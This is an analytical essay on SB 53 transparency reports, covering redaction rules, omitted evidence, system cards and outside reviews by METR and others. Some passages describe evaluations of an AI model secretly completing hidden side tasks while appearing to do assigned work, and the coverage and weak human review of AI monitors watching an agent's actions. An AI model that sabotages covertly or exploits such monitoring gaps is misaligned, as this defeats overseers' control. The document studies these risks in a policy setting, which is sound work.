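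Employees need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. The whistleblower protection in Illinois covers disclosures to the state and other authorities, which probably don't include a private evaluator such as METR. A developer could remove much of the doubt by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on which staff may speak to it and about what, and by publishing those terms with the transparency report.

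## What developers may redact

A developer may remove parts of its transparency report before publishing it. Under section 22757.12(f), as reproduced by Public.Law, a redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The same rule applies to the frontier AI framework.

The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. A note such as "four test questions, removed because the answers could help someone grow a pathogen" would cover both. But the developer must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If naming the subject would point attackers to a weakness, the developer may leave it out.

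SB 53 doesn't require the company to show the full text to anyone. The company must keep the original for five years, however, so the attorney general could demand it during an investigation. The Act doesn't require the company to restore a passage once the danger that justified redacting it has passed. It also makes no exception for trade secrets that the public has an interest in knowing, so a company may withhold a genuine one even if it is the best available evidence about a danger.

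New York and Illinois appear to allow redactions on similar terms. The clearest difference is that, starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois can read the unredacted text.

### Redaction and omission

The duty to explain applies only if a developer "redacts information in a document". Leaving a test out of a summary entirely is not a redaction, so this duty does not cover it.

Suppose two companies each run ten biology tests, and each company's model passes the danger threshold on three of them. The first company lists all ten, blacks out the details of those three and cites public safety. The second writes only that it assessed biological risk under its framework and found it acceptable with current safeguards. Only the first company's readers know that something is missing and can ask about it. The second company has no redactions to justify, and subdivision (f) doesn't require it to keep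 the missing results. The ban on misleading statements still applies, but it is hard to enforce against a short sentence that may be literally true.

Some line like this is unavoidable, because every summary leaves things out and nobody could justify each omission. The problem is that the developer decides how short the summary is.

An outside review of a voluntary report shows that omissions can matter more than redactions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine the organisations that use it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the five redacted passages and privately answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but the answers led it to downgrade one criticism from significant to minor and drop another.

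One answer concerned a test of whether the model could complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. Anthropic had published a success rate of 18%, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. The public report showed no redaction at this point, so readers had no sign that this information was missing.

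METR found the same pattern in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey in which Anthropic had miscounted an answer. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

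### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was redacted far more heavily. It was not a statutory transparency report, and section 22757.12(f) did not apply, because METR wrote it, it covered Anthropic's research rather than a model release, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic set the redaction terms.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that also lists figures on initial training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

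The main published evidence is an index of model capabilities, Anthropic's version of one created by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
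| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was.

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what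 they protected, which suggests that the exception in SB 53's duty to explain redactions addresses a real difficulty.

Readers could still conclude that Anthropic's scores had probably risen faster since October 2025 than before. The public record had been ambiguous because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

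Readers could not check METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, or its finding that no bottleneck was in sight. They had to trust METR on the most important question for the future, whether the acceleration will continue. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument, but it would have let other experts offer their own.

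Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. This view of the trade-off seems fair, because Anthropic had no legal duty to give METR access and might have refused if METR could have published whatever it saw.

Anthropic's reason would probably satisfy SB 53 if the rule applied, because information that would help rivals catch up is close to the ordinary meaning of a trade secret. Anthropic could also argue that speeding up its rivals would endanger the public, but that argument is weaker because any developer could use it to hide almost any technical result.

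### Two redactions from early 2026

Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 contain smaller redactions, and the notes beside them can be compared with SB 53's standard. The comparison is hypothetical because Anthropic explains in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it handles legal requirements beyond the report's scope in separate documents. A weak note in either report therefore doesn't show a breach of the statute.

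One redaction is in the sabotage report, where Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, to hide a secret goal through many tests. A footnote reads only "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." This would probably fall short of the statute because it gives a justification but not the character of what is missing, which could be test results, examples of errors or a description of the training.

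"Intellectual property" is also the wrong category for justifying these redactions, because it includes patents, which are public, while SB 53 protects trade secrets. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of its five redactions, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Commercial information can be a trade secret, but the company would have to show that it was one.

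METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Redacting that information would be the hardest to defend as "necessary".

Anthropic withheld commercially sensitive information where it thought the public benefit of disclosure didn't justify the downsides. This test covers more kinds of information than the statute's, but it also takes the public interest into account, which the statute doesn't require for a trade secret.

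The other redaction, in the February risk report, removes a whole appendix. Anthropic replaced even the title with "Appendix redacted" and gave "public safety considerations" as the reason. Public safety is one of the statutory grounds, but a reader can't tell the appendix's subject or length. A phrase as general as "security procedures" or "biological test results" would seldom help an attacker, although it could in this case. Without a specific reason to withhold even that much, the note looks weaker than the statute requires.

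A smaller redaction in the same report works better because the surrounding text shows roughly what kind of information is missing, even though the footnote is just as short. Anthropic cut some text from a list of measures against the theft of its models, next to a rule that a second employee must approve access.

### Biological and cyber tests

The case for withholding is strongest in biology. A good test question about growing a virus may contain part of a usable procedure, and the answer may contain the rest. Nobody can withdraw the text once others have copied it, and defences against a new pathogen can take years to develop. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because a later model may train on the answers. In the sabotage report, Anthropic says it used hidden marker text to keep public test sets out of its training data, but the method works only if each developer looks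 for the markers.

Information about hacking often needs to stay secret only temporarily. For example, the details of an unpatched flaw are dangerous to publish until someone fixes it, but afterwards they may help defenders more than attackers. Information about a company's monitoring stays sensitive for as long as the company uses the same system, but the company can still publish a good deal of it. In the February risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for over 90% of its staff, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 actions a week, and a researcher read roughly 20 full transcripts. Anthropic also admitted that human review of the commands appeared weak. A developer that wanted to redact every such figure on cybersecurity grounds would have to explain why its own system was more sensitive.

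However, readers can't judge a statement that a model is "below the threshold" without knowing what the test measured, how many attempts the model had, whether it refused to answer and how the company set the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies tell Cotra that they read rivals' system cards to learn about these methods, but the cards rarely have enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Public evidence also lets other scientists judge whether an outside evaluator did a good job.

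Most of this information doesn't describe any dangerous step. OpenAI published its biology scores and thresholds for GPT-6 Astra but not the questions. A would-be attacker could use high scores to choose a model, which is a more serious worry for open-weight models. For models that a company runs itself, it seems right to withhold test questions, answers, working jailbreaks and the exact points where the model helped most, and to publish the rest.

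### Delay, confidential filing and published methods

Delayed release works for information that is sensitive only for a limited time. A company could publish details of a software flaw after it is fixed, or its research figures once rivals have caught up. The five-year rule helps because the original text should still exist. But delay does little to make a dangerous biological procedure safe to publish, and evidence that AI research is accelerating is most useful to legislators while they can still respond to it.

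Confidential filing gives an official the full text immediately. California could extend its existing channel for internal-use summaries to the redacted parts of release reports. Confidential filing protects biological details better than delaying publication does, but the receiving office would need staff who can judge a virology test. The public would still have to trust the officials' reading of the redacted text.

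Publishing methods without the dangerous content lets anyone look for mistakes. Anthropic did this in the sabotage report when it argued that its training didn't reward a model for seeking power. It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for that risk, and none scored above 18. Anthropic kept the environments secret but printed the scoring instructions in full, so METR or any other reader could suggest better wording. A biology report could similarly describe the type of task, the grading and the experts' scores, and include one harmless sample question.

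Publishing methods doesn't prove that the company carried them out properly. Anthropic said in the report that scoring had failed for "a small minority" of environments. METR learned privately that the figure was 4%, and that Anthropic staff had done a basic manual check of those environments.

An outside reviewer can state whether the redacted material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which compares internal models at four companies, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted otherwise. This helps readers judge how far to trust the public version without revealing any secrets. Reviewers can also check how redactions are labeled. METR (2025) did this for an earlier sabotage report and found the redactions accurately marked and justified on balance. To assess omissions, a reviewer would also need to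 ask what the company left out of the report altogether, which METR's two reviews from 2026 did not set out to judge.

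## How statutory reports differ from system cards and model cards

AI companies were already publishing nearly everything that SB 53 requires in a transparency report, at least for some of their models. The statute makes a small part of that practice compulsory for frontier models and leaves the rest voluntary.

### Voluntary reporting before the law

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted online in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to attach a short document to each trained model, covering its intended uses, the uses it wasn't suited to, its data and its test results. The results would be broken down by group, such as age or sex, because an average can hide poor results for one group. In one of their examples, an early version of a classifier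 for toxic comments did badly on comments that mentioned gay people, and a later version did much better.

OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card covers both the model and the product around it, including filters and usage rules. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and compared an early version of the model with the one it released. It did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so readers learned much more about the risks than about how OpenAI had built it.

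Companies then began to promise such reports to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish a report on every significant new public model more powerful than those already available. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, important limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

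At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. They also promised to be open about how they implemented them, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

SB 53's framework requirement closely resembles the Seoul promise, and its item on intended uses comes from the model card. But the statute doesn't require developers to disclose unsuitable uses, results by group, limits on performance or effects on fairness. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. SB 53 doesn't deal with fairness or bias, so a company that cited it as a reason to drop the promise about them would have a poor argument.

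### The deemed-compliance clause

Under section 22757.12(c)(3), as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer complies if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card." The statute therefore requires certain contents rather than a separate document, and a company that already publishes a thorough system card may not need to write anything new.

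The title "system card" has no legal effect by itself. The clause applies separately to the seven basic items and to the four risk summaries, so a card that contains all the basic items but no account of outside evaluators would satisfy the first paragraph but not the second.

A court would probably read the clause as covering only which document may contain the information. But the clause doesn't repeat the deadline or the requirement to publish "clearly and conspicuously", so a company could argue that a late card, or one with a required item buried on page 180, is still "deemed in compliance". That argument is weak because it would let a developer avoid the deadline just by making the report longer.

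The next paragraph of the statute encourages developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in their disclosures, but expressly doesn't require them to. A company can therefore cut its system card down to the listed items without breaking any rule.

### What a Claude system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how little of a system card the law can require. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and hacking, to vetted users. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether training took more than 10^26 operations, so the table shows what the law would require if it had.

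| Subject | Required by SB 53? | In the September card |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | On the cover |
| Means of contact | Yes | Section 1.3, a link to the support page |
| Release date | Yes | The card's own date is on the cover; the introduction gives no separate release date |
| Languages | Yes | Section 1.1 calls the model multilingual but doesn't list languages |
| Kinds of output | Yes | Section 1.1, text only |
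| Intended uses | Yes | No section of their own; the summary names coding, knowledge work and problem-solving as strengths |
| General restrictions | Yes | Section 1.3, a link to the usage policy; section 1 explains who can use Mythos |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Yes, in summary | Sections 2 and 3 |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, the extent of their involvement | Sections 1.5, 2.3.6 and 3.5.2 |
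| Other steps under the framework | Yes, in summary | Spread over several sections, including the cyber safeguards in section 3 |
| Alignment | Only where the framework treats it as a catastrophic risk | Short risk update in section 2.4, full tests in section 6 |
| Training data and crowd workers | No | Sections 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Child safety and mental health | No | Sections 4.2 and 4.3 |
| Political and social bias, elections | No | Section 4.4 |
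| Resistance to instructions hidden in material the model reads | No | Section 5.2 |
| Model welfare | No | Section 7 |
| General capabilities | No | Section 8 |

The three sections most clearly relevant to the statute fill about 48 of the main body's 195 pages, or a quarter. The alignment tests fill another quarter, and the remaining half covers everyday safety, the security of agents, model welfare and capabilities.

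Even the first quarter is far longer than the law requires. The executive summary gives Anthropic's main conclusions on catastrophic risk in about a page. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low and noted that METR's findings were consistent with this. It raised the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That page, plus a few sentences on safeguards, might satisfy the second paragraph of the statute.

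The card is weakest on the simple required items. The introduction doesn't list languages, which would take a few lines, although Anthropic tests multilingual performance later in the card. None of the headings mentions intended uses.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in section 1 from earlier cards. The section numbers in that review also show catastrophic risk, cyber, everyday safeguards, agents and alignment in the same order as before. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is no more specific about intended uses, saying the models are designed for "the most daunting technical challenges".

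### Unmarked passages

In the September card, Anthropic refers to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it also uses for the EU's code of practice, but no heading identifies a statutory report. The section on catastrophic risk is named after the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though Anthropic attributes the tests to both frameworks in the summary. SB 53 requires results only from assessments under the company's statutory framework, so readers can't easily tell which results Anthropic had to publish and which it added.

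Other developers also organise their reports by subject or by their own risk categories. None of the first ten chapter titles in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra refers to the law. Google arranges the main part of its Gemini 4 Argon report around the capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are public, but each applies to many models, and readers can't use it to locate the required items for a particular model.

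A company may not want to label the passages meant to satisfy the statute, because a label could amount to an admission that the model is a frontier model and would show exactly which passages the company considered sufficient. Mixing the required and voluntary parts also lets Anthropic explain a risk once, with all the evidence together. Developers could keep that advantage and still add a one-page index listing each statutory item and the page where it appears. Legislators have a good reason to require an index, since it would make omissions obvious, and companies might not volunteer one for that reason.

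### Penalties and the truthfulness rule

Before 2026, a developer could choose not to publish a system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. Making that choice for a frontier model is now a violation. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), large developers that fail to report, or that make false or misleading statements, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the attorney general sues. Smaller frontier developers face no fine.

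SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. Both rules apply wherever the company makes the statement, including in parts of a system card that the law doesn't require. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

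Ordinary corrections to system cards show how much the word "material" matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, wrongly attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to the new model. Anthropic removed the quotation the next day. The mistake had no obvious bearing on catastrophic risk, so the rule probably didn't apply. In June, two days after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company added a note that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had contributed to one of its biology tests. This omission is closer to what the statute covers, because large developers must summarise how far outsiders were involved. But a prosecutor is unlikely to pursue a missing credit that the company corrected within two days.

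General laws already prohibited companies from deceiving customers, and California is suing OpenAI under the state's older unfair competition law. SB 53 adds a rule specifically against false claims about catastrophic risk. A false claim about political bias or child safety would still fall under the general laws.

New York and Illinois set higher maximum penalties for repeated violations. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois has the same limits as New York's amended law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states also accept a system card or model card that contains the required items, and neither lets private citizens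 sue under its Act.

From 2027, one seriously misleading system card could violate all three laws. The maximum combined penalty would be $3 million if each state treated it as a single first violation, and $7 million if each treated it as a later one. These amounts are small for a large frontier developer. Even for a company that had just passed the $500 million revenue test, $3 million would be 0.6% of a year's revenue, though a lawsuit would also bring legal costs, bad publicity and demands for internal documents.

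New York and Illinois add a requirement that has no equivalent in California or in the voluntary commitments. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. New York requires a new filing every two years and Illinois every year, with penalties of $1,000 a day. Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. The lists should show which companies regard themselves as large frontier developers, but they won't identify the covered models.

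Morrison Foerster confirms that New York's framework must explain how a developer decides whether a modified model needs a report. Davis Polk's shorter list omits this requirement.

### Floor or ceiling

A legal minimum may improve the worst reports, but it may also reduce voluntary reporting if lawyers advise companies to publish only what they must. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that much of the Act codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, which puts competitors under the same rules, but asks whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

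The argument that the legal minimum will become a ceiling on disclosure is that extra detail about catastrophic risk adds legal exposure without helping a company comply. A company that publishes 20 test results might get one wrong, and the attorney general would have less to challenge in a short conclusion. If lawyers do trim the cards, they would probably cut this detail first. Model welfare sections and coding scores create little risk under SB 53, so a company could keep them while disclosing much less about catastrophic risk.

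The headings of the leading companies' 2026 cards show little sign of trimming. Anthropic's November card kept the welfare assessment and added alignment tests that don't appear in September's table of contents, including tests on impossible tasks and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has about 65 pages on subjects such as users under 18, health, hallucinations and alignment before the chapter on its Preparedness Framework. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, kept most of these subjects and listed another mental-health benchmark. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 also has a separate chapter on internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their general approach to internal use in their public frameworks, but they send the summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state in confidence.

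Page counts are harder to interpret. The June card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, while the September card had about 210. The drop may reflect the predicted trimming, but some of the material may instead have moved to the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published between the two cards. The September card updates that report's argument on alignment risk instead of repeating all of it.

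A long card can also omit information readers need to interpret a result. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was still below the next danger threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have crossed it. SB 53 requires a summary of the result but doesn't clearly require that number, so a developer following a minimal reading of the law could leave it out. Its absence here isn't evidence that lawyers removed anything.

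The evidence that the law sets a floor is also mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a card, but in 2026 it published an addendum even for GPT-6.1 Terra. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and thin, while its report on Argon runs past 90 pages and has long sections on loss of control. Both changes are consistent with a floor, but OpenAI was already publishing cards for coding variants before the law took effect, and Google also faced public criticism and new European rules. Both companies' reports go so far beyond California's minimum that it can't explain most of their contents.

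The statutory minimum should matter more for companies that used to publish late, briefly or not at all. xAI, which published its Grok 4 card late, would be a better test of the law's effect than Anthropic. So would a well-funded start-up releasing its first frontier model, although it would have to report only the seven basic items.

So far, the releases of 2026 suggest that the three leading companies are not rapidly cutting their reports to the legal minimum, but California had announced no penalty under SB 53 that year. Companies still have other reasons to publish more than the law requires, because customers want test results and researchers want credit for their work. A first penalty for a statement in a voluntary passage would be a much harder test of whether those reasons are enough. Legislators could make companies less likely to cut back by giving more protection to those that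 promptly correct their own errors, so that publishing an extra result wouldn't look like a needless legal risk.

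## How much the published reports tell outside readers

The leading companies' system cards are much longer than SB 53 requires, but they can still omit what outsiders need to check a conclusion. A developer might report that its model scored 45% on a virology test and conclude that the release is safe. A biologist can see what the developer tested, but to judge whether the test could have revealed a danger, the biologist also needs to know how human experts scored and whether the model refused some of the questions. Readers can compare the model with a rival's only if both companies ran the same version of the test. They can't tell why the developer thought the release acceptable without knowing what score would have changed its decision.

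The more of this a competent outsider can do with a report, the more informative it is. Researchers have partly measured how informative reports are, but much of their evidence predates SB 53, and some of it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the broadest measure of what AI companies make public, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

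The fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition included several companies for the first time, and the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that the team made several indicators stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, but gave no figure in 2025. Training compute, which determines whether SB 53 covers a model, was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

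Most of the indicators don't concern catastrophic risk, so readers can learn little from IBM's score of 95 about whether an IBM model could help someone make a weapon. The findings about testing are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many evaluations but often described them in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model that has memorised the answers will score above its real ability.

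The index's home page still lists the December 2025 paper as the current edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025, but it isn't a new round of scoring. The transparency index therefore can't show whether SB 53 changed anything.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and closer to the subject. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect.

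| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

No company did better at assessing risk than at sharing information, so the experts could often see that a company's tests were weak. They also noticed gaps in how companies use test results to make decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives, and xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

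The index grades companies, based on their policies, research and answers to a private survey as well as their published reports. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disagreed with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The index is a reasonable guide to which companies disclose more, but it doesn't show what is missing from a particular system card.

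### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes that closer inspection possible for one catastrophic risk. In this reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the criteria, a report should explain, among other things, which danger the test relates to, how many questions it has, which safeguards were active, how human experts performed, and what result would rule the danger in or out.

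STREAM rates only the reporting of a test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad one. It also leaves out two important kinds of evidence: trials that measure how much a model helps people, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

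The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the three reports, developers at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight. They could improve a good deal just by copying one another. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete result that would have proved the conclusion wrong.

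All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good practice. They published their reasons for each score, which lets others disagree. They chose reports among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. But OpenAI had used questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. By October 2026 OpenAI was using a multi-select virology test, at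 least for a life-sciences model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists it among eight biology tests.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, the comparison with experts is much more worrying than Google's, which showed only that the model was somewhat better than the last Gemini.

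The number of tests in a report is a poor guide to how well it explains them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten chemical and biological evaluations in the Opus 4 card and none for DeepSeek's R1. But even the best-documented test in the Opus 4 card met fewer than half of the STREAM criteria.

All of this predates SB 53, and nobody appears to have published a STREAM scoring of a report written under the law.

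### Biological weapons in two reports

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, both address the danger that a model could help skilled people develop a new biological weapon. Each company had already decided that its models could help less skilled people make a known weapon of this kind.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
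|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | "CB-2": replaces or greatly speeds up the rare experts needed for a new weapon |
| Test | Predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals (one of four design tests) | An exercise in which people did biology work with the model's help |
| Human comparison | A survey of 14 outside experts helped to set the cut-off | Graders estimated how long the same work would take without the model |
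| Result | 0.42, or 0.45 for a version trained not to refuse | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Result that would signal danger | 0.75 | Unclear, according to Mowshowitz's review |
| Stated uncertainty | The cut-off was hard to set | For Mythos 5 in June, a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Safeguards | Kept those for a "High" model | Stricter limits on biology for the public version than for vetted users |
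| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

The quotation about Mythos 5 is from Anthropic's June card, as reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's report gives a cut-off of 0.75, so readers can check whether the test result supports its conclusion. Astra scored well below the cut-off, and turning off its refusals barely changed the score. A virologist who thinks 0.6 would already be dangerous can dispute the cut-off. Publishing it is also close to stating what result would prove the conclusion wrong, which none of the three reports in 2025 did. OpenAI used the same kind of coronavirus test on GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, so readers can watch for a model that reaches the cut-off.

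Anthropic's report doesn't let outside readers check whether the company applies the same standard to each model. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between the two models, but if the next one saves 25 days and Anthropic again finds it below the threshold, readers won't know whether the standard changed.

But Anthropic's exercise is probably closer to the real danger because it measures help with a longer piece of work, although it relies on graders' guesses about how long people would have taken. Predicting which cells a virus can enter is a narrow skill, and a model that lacks it might still save a weapons team months of work on something else. The most informative report would combine Anthropic's kind of test with OpenAI's kind of cut-off.

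The two companies' accounts of their safeguards are not easy to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

Outsiders have used both companies' disclosures. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on LessWrong, examines Anthropic's conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had disclosed enough for the reviewers to see that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from 28 May, three months before that model's card. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside partners, run more exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments.

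OpenAI again rated its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). For this model, readers also have an evaluator's own account, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). According to the report, the evaluators first received the model on 26 October, three weeks before its release, and got versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards.

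SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability. However, an early version with the separate biology filters turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. A reader who knew only that the released model refuses such requests would not know that refusals had depended heavily on the filters until shortly before launch. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release, too late to help customers who adopted the model at once.

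### The case for more detail

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need detailed evidence to avoid too much or too little caution. They compare dangerous-capability testing with medicine and psychology, where reporting standards helped researchers find weak studies and build on good ones. The virology example supports their argument, because no one could see the improvement until another group repeated the test in a different format.

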